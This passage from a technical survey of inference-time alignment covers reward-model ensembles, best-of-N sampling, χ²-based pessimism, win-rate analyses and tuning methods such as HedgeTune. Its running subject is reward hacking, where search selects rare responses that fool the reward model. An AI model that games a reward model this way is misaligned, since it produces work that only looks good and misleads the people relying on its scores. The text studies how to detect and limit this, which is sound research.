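where q is the true reward, b_j is an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt, and e_j is the rest of the error, which averages zero over the responses. The offsets cannot change which response has the highest mean score, but the errors e_j can. If each of them has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error in the mean has variance

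σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

For five members and ρ = 0.6, this is 0.68σ², compared with 0.2σ² if the errors were independent. Since n independent members would give σ²/n, the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) = 5/3.4 ≈ 1.5

independent members. Ten would be worth 1.56, and no number of members can exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67.

If the offsets are the same for every member, the expected variance between the scores is

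E[V] = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

which is 0.32σ² in the example. Adding the 0.68σ² from before gives σ², the error variance of one member. Each member's error variance therefore splits into a part that averaging leaves in place and a part that averaging removes, and disagreement measures only the part that averaging removes. With independent errors, the disagreement would rise to 0.8σ² while the error in the mean fell to 0.2σ². High average disagreement can thus be the mark of a good ensemble.

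A variance penalty can still help if the ensemble members disagree more on the responses that the mean overrates. If their errors are jointly normal, equally correlated and unrelated to quality, the disagreement on a response is independent of the error in its mean, and subtracting the disagreement just adds noise. If one member occasionally makes a huge mistake, as with response A, the mean's error and the disagreement are both large. Such mistakes would explain why the penalty did better than the mean when Coste and colleagues used noisy labels.

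### Errors that every member shares

Scores alone cannot reveal an error that all members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function h of the response that averages zero to the true reward q and subtracting it from every member's error. The scores and the disagreement stay the same, but the error in the mean changes by h. For example, if all five members score a response 1.1, its true reward might be 1.1, or the response might be worthless and all five scores wrong. Separating the two cases requires outside evidence, such as an answer key, or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

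Researchers often use a stronger reward model as the outside evidence, but its noise is then counted as error shared by all the ensemble members. In a simulation where the true variance of the ensemble mean's error was 0.625, a reference with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two references with independent errors brought it down to 0.623. But independence is hard to establish for learned references. The rank correlation between two reward models from different families was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

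In the exploit example, suppose that an overrated response scores 1.1 with each member that it fools and 0 with the rest. One that fools four members out of five averages 0.88 and loses to any correct response, so even the mean is enough to stop it. If a fifth of the exploits fool every member, 0.02% of responses can still win wrongly, and

accuracy = 0.9998^N − 0.5998^N.

At N = 512, accuracy is 90% with the ensemble mean, compared with 60% with one reward model. It falls to 44% at N = 4,096 and 2% at N = 20,480. The ensemble allows about five times as many samples as one reward model before accuracy drops to the same level. The minimum and the variance penalty do no better than the mean here, because every reward model in the ensemble scores the remaining exploits at 1.1.

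Whether more members would help depends on why the ensemble missed the exploits. If each member independently missed 72% of them, five members together would miss about a fifth and ten would miss 4%, which would raise accuracy at N = 512 to 98%. If the members missed them because of a flaw in their shared training data, ten members would do no better than five.

### How the possible error grows with N

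Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can lose to errors in the ensemble's mean. Let z be the error in the mean for one response, without the offset. They assume that z is sub-Gaussian, which means that for some v,

E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every t.

A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v meets this condition exactly, and any other distribution that meets it has tails about as light. It follows that

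expected overestimate of the winner ≤ b̄ + √(2v ln N),

expected regret against the best candidate ≤ 2√(2v ln N),

where b̄ is the average offset. The overestimate is at most b̄ plus the largest of the N errors, whose expected value cannot exceed √(2v ln N). For the regret, note that the winner has the highest mean score, so the best candidate can lead it in true reward by at most the winner's error minus the best candidate's error. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest, which accounts for the factor of 2. The candidates do not have to be independent.

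For normal errors with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, an ensemble of five members reduces v from 1 to 0.68 and the regret bound by 18%. The bounds for the single model and the ensemble both grow slowly with N. The ensemble's bound at N of about 9,600 equals the single model's bound at N = 512.

The condition on the tails matters a great deal. In the exploit example with one reward model, the error has a variance of only 0.0012. Using that as v gives a bound of 0.25 on the regret at N = 512, but the actual regret is 0.40. The smallest v that satisfies the condition is about 0.087, or 72 times the variance. The bound is then 2.1, which is useless because the regret cannot exceed 1. Afrin and Shihab warn that a variance estimate can be far too optimistic if the errors have heavy tails.

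### Tests on real reward models

In one of their tests on real models, Afrin and Shihab had two small language models write up to 32 responses per prompt and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. An ensemble of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single member, the ensemble reduced the overestimate of the selected response's reward by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but regret by only 10% and 16%.

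Both comparisons are rough. The ensemble's four members included models larger than the one used alone, so some of the gain may come from better members rather than averaging. If the reference reward model is noisy, the errors would look more correlated than they are, and 1.5 would be too low.

A second test avoided these problems by using GSM8K's answer key and trying every combination of five reward models. The base model had only 360 million parameters and got about 3% of its answers right. On 120 test problems with N = 32, choosing by the mean score of all five members gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. That was 2.8 percentage points above the average for the members used individually, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Choosing by the minimum score, with an uncertainty penalty, or with weights based on the members' error covariance gave 10.8% in each case. That is one more correct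 answer than the mean gave, a difference well within chance.

A perfect choice among the same candidates would have scored about 37%, so the ensemble missed nearly three quarters of the problems that it could have got right. Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a formal guarantee from the data without the sub-Gaussian assumption. They estimated the error variance from 80 pairs of responses, which left the guarantee too loose to be informative, and they calculate that a useful estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

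### A weighted product of language models

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, multiply probabilities instead of averaging scores. SLOP is short for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". It gives a response y a probability proportional to

p₁(y | x)^ω₁ × … × p_m(y | x)^ω_m,

where each p_i is the output distribution of a language model or, for a reward model, is proportional to exp(r_i). The weights ω_i can be any numbers, including negative ones.

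Suppose two language models give response a probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and response b probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Response a has the higher average, 0.26 to 0.15, but with both weights at 1, b has the higher product, 0.02 to 0.01. One very low probability can rule a response out, so the product behaves a little like the minimum. Raising the first model's weight to 2 gives a the higher product, 0.005 to 0.004.

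The program samples N responses from one of the models and scores each by a weighted sum of its log-probabilities under the models. The sum uses the sampled model's weight minus 1, because sampling has already applied that model's probabilities once. The program then either picks the response with the highest score or draws one at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Wang and colleagues set the weights by adjusting them step by step to raise the expected accuracy of the choice on 200 problems with known answers.

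In one experiment, Wang and colleagues combined a language model that answers multiple-choice science questions about pictures with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. They fixed the language model's weight at 1 and ruled out negative weights for the reward model. Once the reward model's accuracy dropped to 40%, roughly the level of guessing, calibration lowered its weight to zero, and the system did no worse than the language model alone. Calibration here protects against a reward model that is bad overall. The experiment is less informative about rare exploits, because each question had at most five possible answers, so there was no large set of candidates to search.

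The other experiment pooled four small language models on GSM8K, and each model in turn generated the responses. The table gives the average accuracy for N from 20 to 200. "Best baseline" means the most accurate of several best-of-N rules, which ranked responses by one model's log-probability or by the plain sum.

| Model that writes the responses | One sample | All weights 1 | Best baseline | Calibrated weights |
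|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration gained 1.4 to 3.4 points over the best baseline for the three weaker models but did not improve the strongest. Much of the benefit seems to come from using a strong model to check a weak one's responses. When Gemma wrote the responses, Phi-3.5-mini received a weight of 33.9 and Gemma about −0.04. A single sample from Phi-3.5-mini was still far more accurate than the best of many from Gemma.

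The known answers supply the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab prove necessary. But with positive weights, no calibration can rank an exploit below the correct response if every member scores the exploit higher. Wang and colleagues also show that correlation between members limits an ensemble's accuracy. In a simplified case with two possible answers, five members that are each right 84% of the time reach 99% accuracy together if they are independent, but only 89% if their correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, adding more members would not raise accuracy much above 90%.

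### Several reward models or one better one

Yu and colleagues, who designed caution to work with one reward model, consider ensembles impractical. They argue that training a good reward model takes about as many resources as training a base model, so organisations typically train only one per domain. Coste and colleagues in effect reply that the members can start from an existing pretrained model, and that fine-tuning several copies takes relatively few resources. But the ensembles that did best for Eisenstein and colleagues needed separate pretraining, which uses most of the resources.

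LoRA ensembles need little extra memory, but each member still requires its own run through the network for every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two alternatives that need only one run. The first puts several small output layers on one shared network. Its members have almost everything in common and probably share most of their errors, and *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. The second averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, which leaves no disagreement between members to measure.

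The best-of-N results of Eisenstein and colleagues also allow a comparison between an ensemble of five small reward models and a single model of the next size up, which has about 3.5 to 4 times as many parameters as each member of the ensemble. The figures are win rates, and the ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

| Task and size of each member | Five, different pretraining | Five, same pretraining | One larger model |
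|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 72.1% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 85.0% | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 75.2% | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 79.2% | 77.6% | 77.9% |

The larger model beat the ensemble that takes less compute to build in every row, though by very little in the last, and lost to the more compute-intensive ensemble only once. It also needs less compute per response than either ensemble, since it has fewer parameters than the five members together. The larger model may have had a slight advantage because the judge was an even larger model of the same family. A larger reward model looks like the better first choice, and an ensemble makes more sense once no larger model is available.

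## Keeping the choice close to the base model

An uncertainty penalty requires an estimate of how uncertain the reward is for each response. A search can also be cautious without this estimate, by limiting how much more often it returns a response than the base model would. If a reward model is accurate on average over the base model's responses, it can be badly wrong only about rare ones. Those errors do little damage unless the search makes rare responses common. When N is large, best-of-N does this with responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

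### Coverage and two divergences

Let π be the distribution of the responses that a method returns for a prompt. For each response y, the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is the factor by which the method makes y more likely. Three quantities summarise these ratios:

- the coverage coefficient, C_π = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)];
- the KL divergence, E_π[ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))], which Gao and colleagues used to measure optimisation;
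- the χ² divergence, ½(C_π − 1).

Huang and colleagues include the factor of ½, which the formula for conservative Q-learning leaves out. C_π is 1 if the method copies the base model, and it grows as the method favours responses that the base model rarely writes, so a low value means good coverage. (In the comparison of beam search with repeated sampling, "coverage" meant something else, the share of problems solved.)

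In the exploit example, a policy could return only correct responses, which make up 40% of the base model's output, or only exploits, which make up 0.1%.

| Policy | Ratio | KL divergence | C_π | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only correct responses | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Only exploits | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 499.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second multiplies the KL divergence by 7.5 and the χ² divergence by 666. A χ² penalty therefore penalises rare responses much more heavily than a KL penalty does.

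The coverage coefficient also limits how wrong the scores of the returned responses can be. Write r for the proxy reward, r* for the true reward and ε² for the average squared error on the base model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|r − r*| ≤ √(C_π ε²).

The exploit example has ε² = 0.001 × 1.1² = 0.00121. Best-of-512 returns an exploit 40% of the time, which gives it a C_π of 162, so the inequality limits its average error to 0.442. The actual error, 0.441, is almost equal to this limit because all the error comes from the exploits.

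### What best-of-N can guarantee

Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the base model. No ratio can then exceed N, so C_π is at most N and the average error at most √(N ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors and for large enough N,

regret ≤ R_max × C ln(R_max/ε)/N + √(N ε²),

where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy and R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that the samples include nothing as good as the comparison policy would return, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers reward hacking, and it grows.

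Huang and colleagues prove that no method, however many samples it draws, can guarantee a regret below ¼√(C ε²). For example, suppose that a reward model gives every response the same score and that the responses fall into 100 equally likely groups. In one group the true reward is 0.1 higher than the score, and in the others the score is correct. Then ε² is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. A policy that always answers from the better group has a C of 100 and an advantage of about 0.1, which is √(100 × 0.0001). A search cannot identify that group because its responses have the same score as all the others.

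Best-of-N does not always get close to this limit, even with the best choice of N. With the other quantities fixed, its guaranteed regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the limit is proportional to ε. A thousandfold reduction in ε² would lower the limit by a factor of 32 but best-of-N's guaranteed regret by only a factor of 10 (ignoring a logarithmic factor). Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N's actual regret shrinks no faster than this guarantee.

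An important exception arises when C_∞, the largest single ratio for the comparison policy, is no larger than the average ratio C. The first term of the bound can be replaced by one proportional to exp(−N/C_∞), which vanishes much faster, and under this condition a well-chosen N matches the limit apart from a logarithm. The condition holds on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, because a policy that returns only correct responses, in the base model's own proportions, has the same ratio for all of them, so C_∞ = C. In theory, a more elaborate method can therefore gain little over a well-tuned best-of-N on such tasks.

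### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β × (χ² divergence of π from π_ref).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × relu((r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses that score below λ never appear. Above λ, the weight rises in a straight line with the score. A larger β means more caution, since it lowers the threshold and flattens the line.

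The program cannot list every possible response, so it works from samples.

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Estimate λ. Starting with all N responses, calculate λ = (J − β)/Z, where Z is the fraction of the responses still included and J is the sum of their scores divided by N. If λ is at or above the lowest included score, drop the responses with that score and recalculate. Otherwise stop.
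3. Go through N responses one by one, and accept each with probability w/M, where w is its weight relu((r − λ)/β) and M = (R_max − λ)/β is the highest weight possible. Return the first response accepted.
4. If the program accepts none, return one more sample from the base model.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same N responses for steps 2 and 3, and switched to best-of-N if the program accepted none of them.

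The exploit example uses the theoretically recommended setting β = √(ε²/C), which is 0.022 for C = 2.5. If the samples match the true proportions, J is initially 0.4011 and λ is 0.379. This λ is above 0, the score of the plainly wrong responses, so the program drops them. The new λ is 0.379/0.401 = 0.945, which is below 1, the score of the correct responses, so the program stops. The weights are 7.03 for exploits, 2.48 for correct responses and 0 for plainly wrong ones. With R_max = 1.1, the program accepts every exploit it samples but only 35% of the correct responses.

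This policy works well because exploits are rare and the program stops at the first response it accepts, on average the seventh. It returns an exploit 0.001 × 7.03 = 0.7% of the time and a correct response 99.3% of the time, slightly better than best-of-N at its peak of 98.6%. These rates hold for any sufficiently large N. If N is 4,096, the samples left after the program stops probably include a few exploits, but it never considers them. Best-of-N would look through all 4,096 samples and pick one of those exploits.

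### Why the guarantee does not worsen as N grows

The proof resembles the three-step argument of Jin and colleagues, with whole policies in place of single actions. For any policy π, the coverage inequality gives

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r] − √(C_π ε²) ≥ E_π[r] − ½βC_π − ε²/(2β).

The second inequality holds because √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2, with a = βC_π and b = ε²/β. Apart from a constant, the right side is the quantity that π_β maximises. The algorithm therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward that holds for every policy at once, which makes it pessimistic in the original sense.

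The lower bound for π_β must be at least as high as the one for the comparison policy. Applying the coverage inequality to the comparison policy as well gives

regret of π_β ≤ √(C ε²) + ½βC + ε²/(2β).

The second and third terms account for the regret from too much and too little caution, respectively. With β = √(ε²/C), the three terms add up to 2√(C ε²), which is eight times the lower bound for any method. For the exploit example, the bound is 0.11, while the actual regret is 0.007.

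N does not appear in this bound. More samples only make the estimate of λ more accurate and reduce the chance that the program accepts nothing. Huang and colleagues show that N has to be somewhat larger than R_max/β, which is 50 in the example. Above that threshold, the guarantee holds for every N, up to constant factors.

This guarantee is only a lower bound on accuracy. Huang and colleagues point out that accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the bound. The guarantee also depends on ε², the error on the base model's own responses, so staying close to the base model offers little protection when that model often writes text that the reward model misjudges. If exploits made up 5% of the responses in the example instead of 0.1%, the recommended β would be 0.156 and the algorithm would return an exploit 14% of the time.

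### χ² or KL?

Replacing the χ² divergence with the KL divergence in the objective gives weights proportional to exp(r/β), the same form as in token-level decoding but with the score in place of the value V. The exponential makes the choice more sensitive to small differences among the highest scores. At β = 0.022, scoring 0.1 higher multiplies a response's weight by 94, and the exploits in the example are chosen 19% of the time instead of 0.7%.

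But β does not mean the same thing in the two formulas. At β = 0.1, the lead multiplies the KL weight by only 2.7, and KL weighting also returns an exploit 0.7% of the time. With the best β for each method, accuracy is 99.7% for χ² and 99.4% for KL, so the example gives hardly any reason to prefer χ².

The reason to prefer χ² to KL is KL's worst case. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for some problems, no value of β brings the regret of KL weighting down to about √(C ε²). KL weighting can also require far more samples, because rejection sampling needs at least about as many samples as the largest ratio. That ratio can reach about exp(R_max/β) with KL but is at most R_max/β + 1 with χ². For R_max = 1.1 and β = 0.1, these are about 60,000 and 12. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also treats χ² as the more pessimistic choice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds some evidence from training,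 where it compared the two penalties in five environments and found that χ² often led to a higher true reward.

### Experiments with InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, on 512 problems from MATH, and on the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The base models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four reward models scored the responses, ranging in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ArmoRM (about 8 billion). For each problem, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them.

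With OASST on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. Under InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β, accuracy did not fall and the proxy reward levelled off. The table shows the GSM8K results at N = 2¹³ (8,192) as relative changes from single-sample accuracy, so going from 50% to 55% would count as +10%.

| Base model | OASST: pessimism | OASST: best-of-N | ArmoRM: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-N |
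|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.87% | −5.61% | +12.44% | +13.12% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.25% | −3.06% | +4.79% | +5.87% |
| Mistral 7B | +4.15% | −12.10% | +53.19% | +63.69% |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.20% | −4.35% | +29.66% | +30.49% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but lost some of the benefit of the strongest. The other results follow a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues give exact figures for 44 combinations of base model, benchmark and reward model. Pessimism did better in 20 of the 22 with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the individual differences were too small to be statistically significant, but the loss of more than 10 points for Mistral 7B with ArmoRM was significant.

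The comparison also favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues reported its results for the best β but ran best-of-N only at N = 8,192. Tuning N would have allowed N = 1, which is a single sample and scores 0 by definition. Against a tuned best-of-N, pessimism's advantage would therefore shrink from 6.5 points to at most 0.87 for Phi-3-Mini with OASST, and from 16 points to at most 4 for Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues describe the two methods as similar when N is properly tuned, and they attribute this to the tasks having right-or-wrong answers.

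The experiments do support the claim that InferenceTimePessimism is less sensitive to β than best-of-N is to N. A wrong choice of N can make best-of-N worse than no search, and the safe range of N depends on the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism degraded less over a fairly wide range of β, although avoiding a decline entirely usually took some tuning. Yu and colleagues, who designed the caution penalty, report that it resisted reward hacking better than χ² weighting in their own tests, and that combining the two was about as stable as using caution alone.

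### The price of caution

One objection to InferenceTimePessimism is that it limits the quality of responses even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose the true quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward model is perfect. With β = 0.022, the returned responses average 0.93 in quality, no matter how many samples the program draws. Best-of-N reaches that average with 13 samples and reaches 0.9998 with 4,096.

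Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may be "overly conservative" if the reward model already underestimates the true reward by a wide margin. They also found that, among Gemma 2 2B's responses to one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong response was below its highest score for a correct one. With enough samples, best-of-N would always be right on that problem, so caution could only lower accuracy.

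A single β can also be too cautious for one prompt and suitable for another. On the hard version of the exploit example, where only 1% of responses are correct, β = 0.022 lowers the threshold so far that plainly wrong responses get through, and accuracy is 46%. The recommended setting for that prompt is β = 0.0035, because C is now 100, and it raises accuracy to 88%. Best-of-N peaks at 72%. The algorithm can therefore beat best-of-N on hard prompts, but only if β is set using C and ε², which nobody knows in practice. The section "How much pessimism to apply" covers this choice.

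### Measuring win rate instead of reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-N is better than the earlier theory suggests. Block also worked on that theory. Sriraman and Block replace three of the theory's measures but do not find a mistake in it.

- Success is the win rate, the chance that the returned response is truly better than a random one from the base model, with ties counting as half. Huang and colleagues used the expected true reward.
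- The reward model's error, ε_pw, is how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two random responses is better. (If only one of the two rewards has a tie, that counts as half a disagreement.) This replaces the average squared error.
- The distance between the comparison policy π* and the base model is E_M = E_ref[max(π*/π_ref − M, 0)], which is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. This replaces the χ² divergence.

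The argument for the change is that most reward models learn from comparisons, which show the order of responses but not how far apart they are. Multiplying every score by ten would not change which response best-of-N picks, but it could greatly increase the squared error.

With these measures, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

N ε_pw ln(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/ln(1/ε_pw).

Sriraman and Block also prove that no method can do better, in the worst case, than the lowest possible value of M ε_pw + E_M. A well-tuned best-of-N is therefore optimal apart from a logarithm. The earlier conclusion changes because it depended on rare responses with very high true reward. Missing those can lower expected reward a lot but hardly changes win rate. For example, a response better than 99% of what the base model writes and one better than 99.9% differ in win rate by 0.9 percentage points, even if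 the second has ten times the true reward.

The right measure depends on the task. Win rate suits a chatbot whose developers judge it by comparisons, but it would be a poor measure in a search for a rare breakthrough, where the size of the success matters. On right-or-wrong tasks, the choice makes no real difference, because the win rate is half the accuracy plus a constant. Under both theories, best-of-N with the right N is close to optimal on these tasks.

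The new measures do not remove reward hacking, since the first term still grows with N. Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy, which is to draw N responses, rank them by score and return one at random from the top N/M. Its regret is at most about

E_M + M ε_pw + 1/N,

so extra samples no longer weaken the guarantee. In the exploit example with M = 10, exploits make up 1% of the top tenth, and accuracy stays near 99% however large N is. With M = 100 it is only 90%. M acts much like N in best-of-N and needs the same care, but a larger budget does no harm once someone has chosen it. On the hard prompt, M = 100 also gives about 90%, close to what χ² weighting achieves, with no threshold to estimate and no rejection sampling.

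Sriraman and Block also prove that the win-rate regret of χ² weighting can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of their rule, even when both use their best settings. This result concerns specially constructed cases, and the paper contains no experiments. In their reading of the earlier experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly beat χ² weighting because it was more accurate or needed fewer samples. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever people can tune N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this tuning problem with methods that hedge the choice of the top response. The next section covers these methods.

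### Regularised best-of-N

An earlier approach picks the highest-scoring candidate, as best-of-N does, but first adds a term to each score. The obvious term is based on the KL divergence. For a policy that always returns the same response y, the divergence is −ln π_ref(y | x), so the score becomes r(x, y) + β ln π_ref(y | x). Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, found that this barely improved on best-of-N. The probability of a text depends heavily on its length and exact wording. For 128 responses to one question about actors, the divergence ranged from 627 to 5,870, a spread that can easily outweigh the reward.

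Jinnai and colleagues therefore measured closeness by meaning. Their method returns the response with the highest

r(x, y) + β × (average similarity of y to the N samples).

An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Two sentences that differ only in a contraction are almost identical by this measure, while an unusual response has a low average similarity to the others. Up to a constant, the second term is −β times the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, where the distance between two responses is their dissimilarity. The method is best-of-N when β = 0, but when β is very large the reward has almost no effect and the method picks the most typical response.

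The method needs no access to the reward model's weights or training data, but it has to compare every pair of samples. It could catch an exploit that looks unlike the other responses but would miss one that closely resembles a typical good answer.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, connect this family of methods to pessimism. They use a known result that maximising E_π[r] minus β times the KL divergence is the same as choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of possible errors Δ(y) in the reward. The set contains every Δ for which

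E_ref[exp(Δ(y)/β)] ≤ 1.

If responses with total probability p all have the same error, the set therefore allows an overestimate of at most β ln(1/p). The exploits have p = 0.001, which makes this limit 6.9β, so the set includes their error of 1.1 only if β is at least 0.16. At β = 0.1 the guarantee does not cover them, although KL weighting happened to return an exploit only 0.7% of the time.

The guarantee applies to a version that draws its response at random instead of picking the one with the highest score. In experiments with 128 samples per prompt, this version won between 1% and 42% of comparisons with best-of-N, and in 10 of 15 settings it did worse than a random response. Ichihara and colleagues suspect this happened because the real errors were outside the set, but they did not check. Another likely cause is that the method weights each sampled response by its probability under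 the base model, which sampling has already accounted for, and this double counting favours short, generic text.

The similarity-based method did better. Ichihara and colleagues chose β on 1,000 separate prompts and used Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, as the judge. The table gives win rates against best-of-N on prompts that test for harmlessness, with ties counting as half a win. The second column gives the rank correlation between each reward model and the judge.

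| Reward model | Correlation | Random response | Similarity alone | Reward and similarity | Reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 40.8% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 49.9% | 51.6% |

The large gains came only with the two SHP models, which were so poor on these prompts that a random response did about as well as the one they ranked best of 128. On the other two sets of prompts, one for helpfulness and one for general instructions, the combined method's win rates were between 49.0% and 52.5%. Both papers find that the regularisation helps little or not at all when the reward model already agrees well with the judge.

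The last column is a baseline that subtracts β divided by the number of tokens, which only discourages short responses. Outside the two SHP rows it did as well as the similarity term or slightly better, and it never fell noticeably below best-of-N on any of the three sets. In these tests, regularisation may therefore be partly correcting a difference in how the reward model and the judge score length, rather than an exploit. The judge is also a reward model, and human ratings might not show the same preference.

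## How much pessimism to apply

Each method described so far has a setting that controls how cautious it is, such as N in best-of-N, β in χ² weighting and λ in the caution penalty. The best value depends on the reward model's errors, which are unknown during the search. In the exploit example, best-of-N works best with 12 samples. On the hard version of the prompt, where only 1% of responses are correct, it works best with 239. Without the exploits, more samples would always help.

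Using the same N for every prompt can lower accuracy. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, the best single N is 170, which gives an average accuracy of 77%. Choosing N separately for easy and hard prompts would give 85%.

### Finding the turning point with labelled responses

Someone who can measure the true reward of some responses can work out where it starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* does this by replacing every proxy score with its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1 that ranks the response among everything the base model writes. All N samples fall below u with probability u^N, so the winner's percentile has density N u^(N−1). If g(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-N earns

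f(N) = ∫₀¹ g(u) N u^(N−1) du.

A small increase in N takes probability away from percentiles below e^(−1/N) and adds it to those above. At N = 12, the dividing line is the 92nd percentile. True reward rises as long as the responses above the line are better on balance, and it turns where the gains and losses cancel:

∫₀¹ g(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

For the exploit example, the solution is N = 12.2. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically from a set of responses with known proxy and true rewards.

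The paper also presents a theorem on the "inevitability" of reward hacking. Under the theorem, any true reward that is bounded and never negative either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it need not eventually fall. This claim is too broad, because true reward can turn more than once. Suppose that one response in a million in the exploit example is correct and scores 1.2. Accuracy still climbs to 98.6% and drops to about 1% by N = 8,000, but it then climbs again and passes 99.9% by N = 10 million. For best-of-N, the claim holds if g rises and then falls only once. Looking at the whole curve is therefore safer than trusting the first solution of the equation.

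HedgeTune can also tune two other samplers. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and returns one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which is the KL weighting of the previous section applied to N samples. A very large β makes the choice almost uniform, and a β near zero gives ordinary best-of-N. The paper places the turning point at the β where the proxy percentile and the true reward of the returned responses have zero covariance, so a higher proxy score is no longer associated with a higher true reward.

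Best-of-Poisson is best-of-N with a random N, equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. All the samples fall below u with probability u e^(−μ(1−u)), so the winner's percentile has density

(μu + 1) e^(−μ(1−u)).

This is close to a pure exponential, the distribution with the highest average percentile for a given KL divergence. At the same average percentile, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007. But best-of-Poisson still returns the highest-scoring sample, so exploits harm it as they harm best-of-N. In the exploit example, its accuracy peaks at 98.3% with an average of 15 samples.

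Most of the work is in labelling responses. The paper suggests calibrating once, using a stronger reward model or a language model as the judge if no better measure of true reward exists. When errors are rare, this takes many labels. If the labelled responses include no exploit, accuracy will appear to keep rising with N, and HedgeTune will recommend the largest N available. It takes about 3,000 random labels to have a 95% chance of seeing even one exploit. Labelling mostly high-scoring responses would require far fewer, because the roughly four exploits among 4,096 samples all rank at the top. Anyone with the labels can also calculate f(N) directly for every N and pick the best, so the equation saves little work.

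In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose, but only among the responses the proxy ranked highest. When this affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned β earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. In another experiment, they reused the setup of Coste and colleagues on 800 prompts. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, the right N, μ or β kept it at its peak. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, tuning could not correct its ranking, so the best setting was to ignore the proxy and sample from the base model.

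### Setting caution from the shape of the scores

*Best-of-Tails* chooses the amount of pessimism separately for each prompt and needs no labels. It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and assumes that the share of responses scoring within v of the maximum is v^(1/κ). With κ = 0.1, only one response in 10 billion scores above 0.9. With κ = 1, 10% do, and with κ = 10, 79% do. The paper calls a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. This differs from the heavy-tailed errors in the second section, which were rare but very large.

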